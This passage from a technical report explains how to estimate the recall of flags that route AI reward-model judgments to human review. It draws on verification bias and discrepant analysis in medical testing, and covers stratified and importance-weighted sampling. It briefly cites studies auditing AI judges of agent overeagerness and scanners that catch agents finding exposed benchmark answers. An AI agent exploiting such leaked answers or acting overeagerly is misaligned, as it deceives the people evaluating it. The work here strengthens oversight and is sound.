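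Trying many flags on the same labels and picking the best adds more bias. Suppose ten flags each have a true recall of 50% and catch errors independently. On a gold set with 20 errors, the best of the ten would have a measured recall of 67% on average. Real flags tend to catch many of the same errors, which reduces the effect.

Developers can avoid the problem by tuning on one part of the gold set and measuring recall on another. They can also set the threshold without using the labels, for example by choosing a review quota. Targeted labels work for tuning as long as the final measurement uses a separate random sample.

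### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. O'Sullivan and colleagues distinguish partial verification, in which some patients never get the definitive test, from differential verification, in which different patients get different definitive tests, as in the thrombosis study. The bias is hard to avoid when the definitive test is a biopsy or an operation, because doctors cannot justify the risk for patients who seem healthy. Begg and Greenes published a widely used statistical correction in 1983.

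Broemeling collects results from several reviews that counted how often the bias occurred. Greenes and Begg found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980. Bates, Margolis and Evans found the same in at least a third of 54 pediatric studies. Philbrick, Horwitz and Feinstein found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

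Later counts of partial verification bias vary by field. In *Rapid Antigen Group A Streptococcus Test to Diagnose Pharyngitis*, a review of throat tests that laboratories can check cheaply with a culture, 48 of 59 studies avoided the bias. About two-thirds of the studies in *O6-Methylguanine-DNA methyltransferase protein expression by immunohistochemistry in brain and non-brain systemic tumours* did not clearly avoid it. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, still describe the bias as frequent.

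The effect on sensitivity, the medical term for recall, can be large. Many studies of stool tests for hidden blood, a common screen for colorectal cancer, gave a colonoscopy only to people who tested positive. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Rosman and Korsten that found a pooled sensitivity of 70% in studies with verification bias and 36% in studies without it. By the odds formula, a gap of this size would arise if doctors verified positive results at about four times the rate of negative ones.

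A smaller imbalance also inflates recall. *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing* (2026) used hospital records in which 71% of patients with a positive stool test had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative one. At these rates, a test with a true sensitivity of 50% would appear to have a sensitivity of 71%, assuming that doctors chose patients within each group at random.

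Verification bias can inflate sensitivity without changing the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of sensitivity multiplied by the odds of specificity. If selection within each group is random, unequal sampling multiplies the odds of sensitivity and divides the odds of specificity by the same number, so their product does not change. In the worked example, the ratio is 13.9 both in the population and in the gold set with a naive recall of 98.9%. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which partial verification raised the diagnostic odds ratio by only 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. That result is therefore not evidence that the bias in sensitivity is minor.

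### Discrepant analysis

Discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution, evaluates a new test against an established one that also makes mistakes. A laboratory runs both tests on every specimen and applies a third test, the resolver, only where they disagree. If the resolver contradicts the established test, the laboratory changes that test's result, but it leaves all agreements unchanged. The equivalent for AI rewards is to compare a reward model with an AI judge, have a person settle their disagreements, and count every agreement as correct.

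FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written by the US agency that regulates medical tests, advises against this practice. It gives an example with 220 people whose true condition is known:

| New test | Established test | People | With the condition | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
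| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A perfect resolver agrees with the new test in 8 of the 9 disagreements. After the laboratory changes those 8 results, apparent agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%, and the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition, or 97.8%. Its true sensitivity is 44 of 51, or 86.3%. Both tests missed 6 people with the condition, and the resolver never examined them.

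This revision can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, so even replacing the resolver with a coin flip would raise apparent agreement. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity from disagreements alone. An unbiased estimate requires a resolver that is a reference standard, applied to at least some of the people on whom the tests agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) also reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis. It describes variants that retest a sample of the agreements, but calls for more research on whether these remove enough of the bias.

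The resolver may also be biased toward one side. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* includes four studies in which the resolver, like the new panel, used PCR, a method that copies genetic material to make it detectable. The resolvers generally agreed with the new panel when only it was positive, as the reviewers expected, but more often agreed with the standard methods when only those were positive. An AI judge from the same model family as one of the two judges that disagree could have a similar bias.

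Laboratories still use discrepant analysis. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026), researchers ran a third test only on the specimens on which two respiratory panels disagreed, then used the majority result of the three as the comparison standard for a further analysis. When the two panels agreed, they already formed a majority, so the third test could not expose an error they shared. Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, found that a new panel detected 85.4% of the infections that comparison methods had reported. After they investigated only the discordant results, the figure rose to 95.3%. They published both figures, but calculated the second as if every agreement were correct.

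Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, used the same kind of retesting more carefully. Their new panel and an established one gave 86 discordant results, and a third test matched the new panel's result in 55 of them. They reported this count but did not change any result. They explained that the third test was run only on discordant specimens and was another PCR panel with its own design and sensitivity. The specimens had also been stored longer by the time of the retest.

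Not reclassifying the results gave a noticeably lower detection rate for rhinovirus and enterovirus, which the panel reports as a single target. The new panel detected 172 of the 188 infections that the established panel had reported, or 91.5%. The third test found the virus in only 3 of the 16 specimens that were positive only on the established panel, and in 2 of the 5 that were positive only on the new one. Reclassifying the results to match the third test would have raised the detection rate to 174 of 177, or 98.3%.

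### Sound uses of a targeted gold set

Developers may reply that they chose a gold set by uncertainty to find failures, not to measure recall, and it works well for that purpose. In the worked example, labeling 900 flagged items and 100 unflagged ones uncovers about 273 errors, compared with 57 from labeling 1,000 items drawn at random from the population. Developers can correct these errors, study them, or train on them. They can also estimate precision if they drew the flagged items at random.

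A targeted search among unflagged items can also set an upper limit on recall. If reviewers have found all 3,000 errors among the flagged items, and a search for confident mistakes finds 500 more among the unflagged ones, recall is at most 3,000 / 3,500, or 86%. The search does not need to be random, because any errors it misses would only lower recall further. A search that finds nothing does not show that recall is high, because it may have missed errors.

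Comparing flags is sound only if the gold set does not favor one of them. Suppose flag B, like the original flag A, selects 10,000 items and catches 3,000 errors, so the two have the same true recall. They have 1,800 of those errors in common. If the gold labels come from A's review log, A has a naive recall of 100% and B has one of 60%, and using B's log instead reverses the figures.

The comparison becomes fair if every item that either flag selects gets a gold label. This gold set contains 4,200 errors, so each flag has a naive recall of 71%. That is still above the true 52.6%, but the ratio between the two flags' recalls is correct, because the 1,500 errors that both flags miss are absent from both denominators.

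Labeling only the items that one flag selects and the other doesn't is enough to show which flag catches more errors, because the errors that both catch add equally to each total. Here each flag catches 1,200 errors that the other misses, so they tie. This method fits FDA's view that a reference standard applied to disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often, but it does not measure either flag's recall.

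A prostate cancer screening study by Day and colleagues illustrates both the fair comparison and its limit. Each of the 403 men analyzed had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, and doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. Among the 166 men who had a biopsy, 16 had clinically significant cancer. MRI had been positive for 14 of these 16, ultrasound for 9 and the blood test for 6. MRI therefore detected about 2.3 times as many cancers as the blood test, and cancers that all three tests missed would not change that ratio. The ratio is still somewhat uncertain because 17 men with a positive result withdrew before their biopsy.

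The sensitivity of MRI is much less certain. It was 14 of 16, or 87.5%, among the men who had a biopsy, but 220 men with three negative results did not have one. Four cancers among them would lower it to 70%. Begg and Greenes's correction gave 87.9%, close to the unadjusted figure, but it assumes that those 220 men had the same cancer rate as the men with three negative results who did have a biopsy, and there was only one such man. He was also not chosen at random, but had the biopsy because software had found a suspicious lesion on his scan. If he had had cancer, the correction would have counted all 220 men as cancer cases. Day and colleagues therefore recommend that studies verify a random sample of the people who test negative.

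## Estimating recall from random samples of flagged and unflagged items

A review log doesn't show how many errors went unflagged, but an operator can estimate that number from a random sample of unflagged items. With a second random sample from the flagged items, the operator can estimate recall. The two sampling rates can be very different, as long as the operator scales the number of errors in each sample up to the size of its group.

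### The procedure

1. Freeze the flag, including its threshold.
2. List every judgment in the population, and record whether the flag selected it. The flagged and unflagged items form two strata, which are groups with their own sampling rates.
3. Draw a random sample from each stratum, with sizes fixed in advance.
4. Get a gold label for every sampled item from people who cannot see its flag status.
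5. Multiply the error rate in each sample by the number of items in its stratum.
6. Divide the estimated number of flagged errors by the estimated number of all errors.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this estimator for legal document search, where the retrieved documents correspond to flagged items.

Freezing the flag prevents the bias that comes from tuning and measuring it on the same labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, make freezing a condition of all their guarantees for filters that pass items on to review. An operator who changes the flag after learning the result needs fresh labels to measure the new version, even if the operator learned only that the flag missed its target.

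The second step requires a log of unflagged judgments, which a system that stores only its review queue does not have. In the fourth step, labelers should not swap a sampled item for an easier one, because judgments of hard items may be wrong more often. Mixing both samples into one shuffled queue helps hide from labelers which items were flagged.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a small check of this kind on three AI judges of agent behavior. For each judge, the researchers sampled four positive verdicts, three negative ones and three borderline cases. They hid the verdicts from the annotator and weighted the results to represent the full set of audits. They intended the check to detect substantial miscalibration, not to give a precise estimate. If a judge had missed the behavior in 20% of the cases it marked negative, a sample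 of three would contain no miss about half the time.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the method on a larger scale. They built AI scanners that search records of agent runs for flaws in the benchmark, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. After freezing the scanners, they aimed to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They weighted each labeled transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. For exposed answers, they labeled 333 of 1,081 transcripts and estimated that a scanner running on GPT-5.4 had 70% recall, with a 95% interval from 58% to 84%. However, the human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their labels toward agreeing with the scanners.

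### The estimate from the 900/100 gold set

In the worked population, a gold set with 900 flagged and 100 unflagged items had a naive recall of 98.9%. If the operator drew the items at random within each stratum, the same labels give a sound estimate:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the population | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Gold labels | 900 | 100 |
| Errors found | 270 | 3 |
| Error rate in the sample | 30% | 3% |
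| Estimated errors in the population | 3,000 | 2,700 |

Estimated recall is 3,000 / (3,000 + 2,700) = 52.6%. This matches the true value because the example assumes that each sample contains its expected number of errors. Real samples vary, and each unflagged label here stands for 900 items. With 2 missed errors in the sample instead of 3, the estimate would be 62.5%, and with 4 it would be 45.5%. The sample also has a 5% chance of containing no missed errors, which would make estimated recall 100%.

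### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction for verification bias is the same calculation. It estimates the number of diseased patients with each test result by multiplying the number of patients with that result by the disease rate among the verified ones. The corrected sensitivity is the estimated number of diseased patients who tested positive divided by the estimated total number of diseased patients.

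*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the correction to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them also had angiography, the invasive definitive test.

| Scan result | Patients | Verified | Diseased among verified | Estimated diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 | 650 |
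| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 | 144 |

Doctors had verified 30% of the positive results but only 3.5% of the negative ones. The naive sensitivity is 195 / 200 = 97.5%, and correcting for the unequal verification rates lowers it to 650 / 794 = 81.9%.

The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who was verified. If so, patients with negative scans should have the same disease rate, apart from chance, whether or not they had angiography. The assumption fails if, for example, doctors sent some of these patients for angiography because of worrying symptoms. When Arifin and Yusof used a model in which verification could also depend on the disease itself, estimated sensitivity fell to 71.2%. We cannot tell from the records which assumption is right, because they contain no disease status for the 2,217 patients who did not have angiography.

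With a random sample, the assumption holds by design because only chance and the flag decide which items get a label. Old labels may not meet this assumption. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds that when other patient information also influences referral for verification, even the disease rates among positive and negative results become biased. In reward review, the corresponding rates are precision and the residual error rate among unflagged items.

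An operator who has only old labels can still test how much estimated recall depends on the assumption. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by Zhou that tries a range of values for how much more likely diseased patients were to be verified than healthy ones. Suppose the 900 flagged items in the worked example were chosen for labeling at random, but the 100 unflagged ones were not. If an unflagged error was between half as likely and twice as likely to be labeled as a correct unflagged judgment, estimated recall ranges from 36% to 69%.

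### Dividing labels between the strata

Recall depends only on the ratio of flagged errors to missed errors. The logarithm of the estimated ratio is convenient because each sample contributes a separate term to its variance. If p₁ and p₀ are the error rates among flagged and unflagged items, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labels, then:

variance of the log ratio ≈ (1 − p₁) / (n₁ × p₁) + (1 − p₀) / (n₀ × p₀)

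standard error of recall ≈ recall × (1 − recall) × √(variance of the log ratio)

The sizes of the strata do not appear in the variance because they only multiply the ratio by a known constant. Webber's formula also reduces the variance according to the share of each stratum that is labeled, but this reduction is small in the worked example. Arifin and Yusof's formula has the same two terms plus a third that accounts for the patients themselves being a sample from a larger population. For the worked population, this third term would add only 0.0001 to a variance of at least 0.052.

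Moving one label from the flagged to the unflagged sample raises the first term by about (1 − p₁) / (p₁ × n₁²) and lowers the second by about (1 − p₀) / (p₀ × n₀²). The variance is lowest when these changes are equal, so each sample size should be proportional to √((1 − p) / p) for its stratum. In the worked example, this is √(0.7 / 0.3) = 1.53 for flagged items and √(0.97 / 0.03) = 5.69 for unflagged ones, so the best split is about 21% flagged and 79% unflagged.

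| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Expected missed errors found | Standard error of recall | Standard error of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 3 | 14.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 500 | 15 | 6.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 800 | 24 | 5.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 900 | 27 | 6.1 points | 4.6 points |

With 900 flagged and 100 unflagged labels, 99% of the variance comes from the unflagged sample. The standard error for this split is also the least reliable in the table, because the approximation is poor when a sample contains so few errors.

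A simple random sample of the whole population would contain about 100 flagged and 900 unflagged items, so its standard error of 6.1 points is close to the best. The sample also does not depend on this particular flag, so an operator could use the same labels to measure any other flag designed without using them.

The best split of the sample between flagged and unflagged items can differ greatly depending on whether the goal is to estimate recall or the overall error rate. For an overall rate, the usual rule is Neyman allocation, which makes each sample proportional to the stratum's size multiplied by its standard deviation. In the worked population this gives 23:77, which is close to the best split for recall only because recall is near 50%. If the residual error rate were 0.3% instead of 3%, recall would be 91.7%, and Neyman allocation would give 48:52, while the best split for recall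 would be 8:92.

The error rates are unknown before labeling, so an operator needs a split that works reasonably well for many of them. Webber calculated interval widths for a population of 5 million documents, 500,000 of them retrieved, with 5,000 labels to divide. Across several combinations of precision and recall, giving 20% of the labels to retrieved documents and 80% to unretrieved ones came reasonably close to the narrowest interval. The split mattered most when recall was high and precision low, and hardly at all in the opposite case. Webber notes that the 20:80 split makes it harder to estimate precision accurately.

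The worked population gives a similar result. The next table varies the residual error rate but keeps the flagged items and the 1,000 labels the same.

| Residual error rate | Flag recall | Best split | Standard error with best split | Standard error with 20:80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 91.7% | 8:92 | 4.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 3% | 52.6% | 21:79 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 10% | 25.0% | 34:66 | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |

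A pilot sample can also guide the split between flagged and unflagged items. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes such a pilot, although its purpose was to reduce bias in a regression that used AI-assigned labels. The pilot covered 350 records and found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Misses caused an estimated 91% of the bias, so the plan assigned the second wave of labels to unflagged records. Under a modified labeling rule, misses caused only about half of the bias, and the second wave covered both groups. Webber warns that adjusting a sample based on its own results can bias the estimate, so the operator should write down the rule for the second wave before starting the pilot.

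### When every flagged item already has a gold label

In many systems, reviewers check every flagged item anyway. If their verdicts are good enough to serve as gold labels, the operator knows the number of flagged errors exactly and can spend the whole labeling budget on unflagged items. The estimate becomes:

recall = known flagged errors / (known flagged errors + unflagged items × error rate in the unflagged sample)

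The flagged term drops out of the variance. In the worked example, labeling 1,000 unflagged items gives a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.7 points for the best split of 1,000 labels between flagged and unflagged items. Labeling about 620 unflagged items would be enough to match the 5.7 points.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use the same design to set a lower limit on recall, which follows from any upper limit on the number of missed errors. If review catches 3,000 errors and the sample shows, at some level of confidence, that it misses at most 3,500, recall is at least 3,000 / 6,500, or 46%, at the same confidence.

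Routine review is often less careful than gold labeling, and mixing the two standards gives a misleading figure. Suppose reviewers recognize only 80% of the 3,000 flagged errors, so the log contains 2,400, while experts label the unflagged sample correctly. The formula then gives 2,400 / (2,400 + 2,700) = 47%, which overstates the catch rate (42.1%) and understates flag recall (52.6%). To avoid this, the operator can have the same experts label a random sample of flagged items, including ones that reviewers passed as correct.

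### Why small samples overstate recall

With random sampling, the estimated number of errors in each stratum is unbiased: its average over all possible samples equals the true number. Estimated recall is a ratio of such estimates, so its average can differ from the true recall.

In Webber's example, 1,000 of the 2,000 retrieved documents are relevant, as are 3,000 of the 100,000 unretrieved documents. True recall is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25%. With 100 labels in each group, the average estimate is 31%.

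The cause is that the unretrieved sample contains only 3 relevant documents on average, and each one represents 1,000 documents. If the retrieved sample contains its expected 50 relevant documents, finding 3 in the unretrieved sample gives an estimate of 25%. Finding 4 lowers the estimate by 5 points, but finding 2 raises it by 8, and finding none raises it to 100%. The overestimates are larger than the underestimates, so they do not cancel.

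The same happens in the worked population. With 900 flagged and 100 unflagged labels, the average estimate is about 57% instead of 52.6%. With 200 flagged and 800 unflagged labels, the bias is only about 0.3 points.

Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a bad incentive to sample fewer unretrieved items. A smaller sample is less likely to contain a miss, and if it contains none, the estimated recall is 100%. In the worked population, an operator who labeled only 20 unflagged items would have a 54% chance of reporting 100% recall. A report should therefore state how many unflagged items were labeled and how many of those were errors, along with the recall estimate.

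### When finer strata help

An operator can divide the flagged and unflagged items into smaller strata before sampling. The operator then estimates the number of errors in each stratum and calculates recall as the total for the flagged strata divided by the total for all strata. Finer strata make the estimate more precise if their error rates differ, especially if the operator labels extra items from the strata where errors are more likely.

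Confidence bands are a natural way to group unflagged items for sampling, because items just below the threshold may be wrong more often than the rest. Task types can also have very different error rates. High-reward outputs matter if a system selects responses by reward, because selection favors responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose 15,000 of the 90,000 unflagged items in the worked population are high-reward outputs with an error rate of 10%, and the other 75,000 have an error rate of 1.6%. There are still 2,700 missed errors. The operator has 800 labels for unflagged items:

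| Sampling of unflagged items | High-reward labels | Other labels | Variance of estimated missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stratum | about 133 | about 667 | 100% |
| Two strata, in proportion to size | 133 | 667 | 97% |
| Two strata, Neyman allocation | 259 | 541 | 82% |

Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size hardly helps here. Neyman allocation is as precise as using about 970 labels without the finer strata. With 200 flagged labels as before, it reduces the standard error of recall from 5.7 to 5.3 points.

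*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when estimating the accuracy of language models. They grouped test questions by how much a smaller model's repeated answers differed in meaning. In one test, sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error to 91% of that of a simple random sample, and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 84%. Across four benchmarks, their method needed 23% fewer labels on average for the same precision.

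They also found that more strata are not always better. Five strata left 84% of the error, compared with 89% for two and 86% for eight. With many strata, each gets few labels. In a recall estimate, an unflagged stratum with no errors in its sample adds nothing to the estimated number of missed errors, even if the stratum contains some.

The score that defines the strata does not have to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that confidence only divides the population into bands, and that the estimate is valid because of random sampling within each band and correct weighting. A poor score wastes the effort of stratifying but does not bias the estimated error counts. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also describes a way to use scores after sampling. If the sampled items in a stratum happen to have higher scores than the stratum as a whole,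 the method can adjust their average human rating downward.

When the labeled items were not chosen at random, finer strata can reduce bias as well as variance. In the heart scan data, age may have influenced who had angiography, and Arifin and Yusof's sensitivity estimate rose from 81.9% to 84.0% when they included age group in the correction. Day and colleagues applied the correction separately to all eight combinations of results from their three prostate cancer tests. This works only if every combination with unverified patients also has enough verified ones, and too few of the men with three negative results were verified.

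Finer strata also allow a separate recall estimate for each task type, but each estimate needs enough labels of its own. Mohl and colleagues saw large differences in scanner performance between benchmarks but had few labels for each benchmark.

An operator comparing several flags can divide the items into strata according to which flags selected them. With two flags, the strata are the items selected by both, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Webber describes this design in the TREC Legal Track, an evaluation of document search systems, where the documents that no system had retrieved formed a separate stratum. In the earlier comparison of flags A and B, a random sample of the items that neither flag selected would provide an estimate of the number of errors both missed, which was 1,500. Including those errors would lower each flag's recall from the naive 71% to about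 52.6%.

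## Estimating recall when each item has its own sampling probability

Stratified sampling gives every item in a group the same chance of getting a gold label. An operator with a risk estimate for each item can instead give each one its own sampling probability, so that more labels go to the items that matter most for recall. The recall estimate remains sound if each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of its sampling probability. But badly chosen probabilities can make the estimate much less precise than one from a simple random sample.

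### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose a population has only five reward judgments, three of them wrong. A computer decides at random, independently for each item, whether to send it for a gold label:

| Item | Flagged | Judgment | Sampling probability | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Wrong | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | Right | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | No | Wrong | 0.2 | 5 |
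| 5 | No | Right | 0.2 | 5 |

The importance weight is one divided by the sampling probability. Item 4 enters one sample in five, so it counts as 5 errors when it is sampled and as 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. Items 1 and 2 also average 1. The weighted number of errors therefore averages 3, the true number, even though the operator expects to pay for only 2.4 labels.

Recall is the ratio of two such counts:

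estimated recall = total weight of sampled errors that were flagged / total weight of all sampled errors

If the sample contains items 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 5) = 37.5%. True recall is 2 / 3, or about 67%. The estimate is 100% whenever the sample omits item 4, which happens 80% of the time, and the average estimate over all samples is 85%. Small stratified samples have the same upward bias, which shrinks as the sample finds more errors. When all items in a stratum have the same probability, the formula gives the stratified estimate.

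As in importance-weighted active learning, every item needs a sampling probability above zero, and the operator has to record it before anyone labels the item. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the weighted count stays unbiased even if the probability depends on the item's content and on every label collected so far. The probability may not depend on the item's own label. If an operator raised it after learning that the item was an error, that error would get too little weight and the count would be too low.

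### The best probabilities for recall

In a large sample, the error of the estimate is approximately:

estimated recall − recall ≈ sum over sampled errors of weight × (flag − recall) / number of errors in the population

Here "flag" is 1 for a flagged item and 0 for an unflagged one. A flagged error in the sample pushes the estimate up, and a missed error pushes it down. With an independent random decision for each item, the variance is:

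variance ≈ sum over all errors of (flag − recall)² × (1 / probability − 1) / (number of errors)²

The operator doesn't know which items are errors and has to use each item's chance of being one. The part of the variance that depends on the design is then a sum of terms of the form chance of error × (flag − recall)² / probability. A small increase in one item's probability reduces its term at a rate of chance of error × (flag − recall)² / probability². If this rate differed between two items, moving some probability from one to the other would lower the variance at no cost in labels. At the optimum the rates are equal, which gives:

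best sampling probability ∝ √(chance of error) × |flag − recall|

Because of the square root, an item that is four times as likely to be an error gets only twice the sampling probability. The second factor hardly matters in the worked population, where it is 0.47 for flagged items and 0.53 for unflagged ones. At a recall of 90%, it would be 0.1 and 0.9, so an unflagged item would get nine times the sampling probability of a flagged item with the same chance of error.

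The previous section divided the unflagged items into 15,000 high-reward outputs and 75,000 others. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the formula gives:

| Group | Items | Chance of error | Sampling probability | Importance weight | Expected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 30% | 2.57% | 39 | 257 |
| Unflagged, high reward | 15,000 | 10% | 1.65% | 61 | 248 |
| Unflagged, other | 75,000 | 1.6% | 0.66% | 151 | 495 |

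The standard error of recall is 5.6 points, compared with 6.0 if all unflagged items had the same sampling probability. Fixed sample sizes gave a lower standard error of 5.3 points for the same three groups, because the number of labels from each group varies when each item is sampled independently.

*Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010) derives the sampling distribution that estimates the F-measure with the lowest variance. The F-measure combines precision and recall, and equals recall when recall has all the weight. The best distribution depends on the recall itself and on each item's chance of error, which the operator is trying to learn and so has to guess. As with poorly chosen strata, a wrong guess raises the variance, sometimes by a lot, but does not bias the error counts.

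### Why the flag's own uncertainty is a risky guide

The uncertainty score used to flag items is the easiest stand-in for an item's chance of error. But the missed errors are those with low uncertainty scores, so sampling by the score gives them small probabilities and therefore large weights.

Suppose the weights in a sample add up to 3,000 flagged errors and 2,700 missed ones, so estimated recall is 3,000 / 5,700 = 52.6%. The operator then finds one more missed error, in a high-confidence item that had a sampling probability of 0.0005. That error has a weight of 1 / 0.0005 = 2,000, so the estimate drops to 3,000 / 7,700 = 39.0%.

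More often the opposite happens. Suppose 40,000 of the 90,000 unflagged items have this probability, and 1,000 of the 2,700 missed errors are among them. On average, the operator labels 20 of these items and finds 0.5 errors. In 61% of samples the operator finds none, and estimated recall is 3,000 / 4,700 = 63.8% even if the sample measures everything else perfectly. With one such error it is 44.8%, and with two it is 34.5%. The weighted count is correct on average, but most samples overstate recall, and the operator can't tell this from the samples themselves. Discarding the rare large weight as an outlier would make the weighted count too low on average, so recall would be systematically overstated.

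Imberg and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Sampling in Unbiased Active Learning*, also found that uncertainty sampling, whether random or deterministic, led to worse predictions than simple random sampling on some of their datasets.

### Limiting the weights

Setting a minimum sampling probability caps the weights. With a minimum of 0.005, no error counts as more than 200, and one extra missed error would lower the estimate from 52.6% to only 50.8%. Applying this minimum to all 90,000 unflagged items uses at least 450 of the 1,000 labels. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) prove a limit on the error of weighted estimates that is proportional to one divided by the minimum probability, so halving the minimum doubles the limit. The 2010 analysis by Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues gives a less pessimistic limit, whose main term grows only with the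 square root of the largest weight. Only items that contribute to the count affect this limit, so low probabilities on correct judgments do no harm, but the operator can't tell in advance which judgments are correct.

Another remedy is to mix the uncertainty-based probabilities with uniform ones. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use this formula:

mixed probability = (1 − share) × uncertainty-based probability + share × uniform probability

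They choose the share using historical labels if there are any. When they collect labels in sequence, they set it to 0.5 by default.

In the population with 40,000 very confident items, uncertainty-based sampling could use probabilities of 0.048 for flagged items, 0.0005 for the very confident ones and 0.01 for the other 50,000 unflagged items. This gives 1,000 labels in expectation, the same as uniform sampling with a probability of 0.01 for every item.

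| Share of uniform sampling | Largest weight | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 13.7 points |
| 25% | 348 | 7.0 points |
| 50% | 190 | 6.1 points |
| 70% | 140 | 6.0 points |
| 100% | 100 | 6.6 points |

Pure uncertainty sampling has about twice the standard error of uniform sampling, but a mixture of the two has a lower standard error than either. (The 6.6 points for uniform sampling is higher than the 6.1 in the previous section because the earlier estimate also used the known sizes of the two strata.) A small share of uniform sampling would not be enough, because at 5% a very confident error would still count as about 1,000 errors.

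A third remedy replaces the flag's score with a separate error predictor. For numerical predictions, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. They use data the first model wasn't trained on, because a model's errors on its own training data look too small. For a reward system, the predictor could use information that isn't part of the flag, such as response length or the verdict of a judge from another model family. Its training data must also include confident errors, and a review log has none. In the population above, the error rate is 2.5% among the very confident items and 3.4% among the other unflagged items. A predictor that matched these rates would give the two groups similar sampling probabilities, 0.77% and 0.90%, and reduce the standard error to 5.9 points. Since no real predictor is this accurate, Zrnic and Candès mix in uniform sampling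 here as well.

### Adjusting the estimate with a predictor

An error predictor can also improve the estimate after sampling, without biasing the error counts. Zrnic and Candès call their version active statistical inference. They start from the predictions for all items and use the gold labels to correct them. For a count of errors, their formula is:

estimated errors = sum over all items of predicted chance of error + sum over sampled items of weight × (gold label − predicted chance of error)

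The gold label is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct judgment. Suppose an unflagged item has a predicted chance of error of 0.02 and a sampling probability of 0.01. If it is an error, it contributes 0.02 when it is not in the sample and 0.02 + 100 × 0.98 = 98.02 when it is. The average is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 98.02 = 1, which matches its gold label. Any other prediction would give the same average, because the correction removes on average whatever the prediction got wrong. This holds only if the prediction doesn't use the item's own label, though it may use earlier labels.

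To estimate recall, the operator applies the formula separately to flagged and unflagged items, then divides the flagged count by the total. The best sampling probability is now proportional to √(expected squared prediction error) × |flag − recall|. If the predictor uses only the average error rates, 30% for flagged items and 3% for unflagged ones, flagged items get 21% of the labels, the same as in the best stratified split.

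The gain depends on how well the predictor separates errors from correct judgments. Suppose a predictor identifies 3,000 unflagged items with an error rate of 50%, and the remaining 87,000 have an error rate of 1.4%. If its predicted rates match these, the adjustment reduces the variance of the estimated number of missed errors by 28% under uniform sampling. A predictor that gave every unflagged item a 50% chance of error would multiply the variance by about eight. The estimate would still be unbiased but too imprecise to be useful.

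Zrnic and Candès tested the method on opinion surveys, census data and protein research. In the most favorable cases, it needed over 80% fewer labels than classical random sampling. Those studies did not involve rare errors in a model's most confident judgments, where a predictor has much less information to use.

### Choosing between active and uniform sampling

The table of mixtures shows that some uniform sampling helps, but the best share depends on error rates that the operator doesn't know. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives a way to choose that share. It defines a path from an active sampling rule at ρ = 0 to uniform sampling at ρ = 1, keeping the expected number of labels constant.

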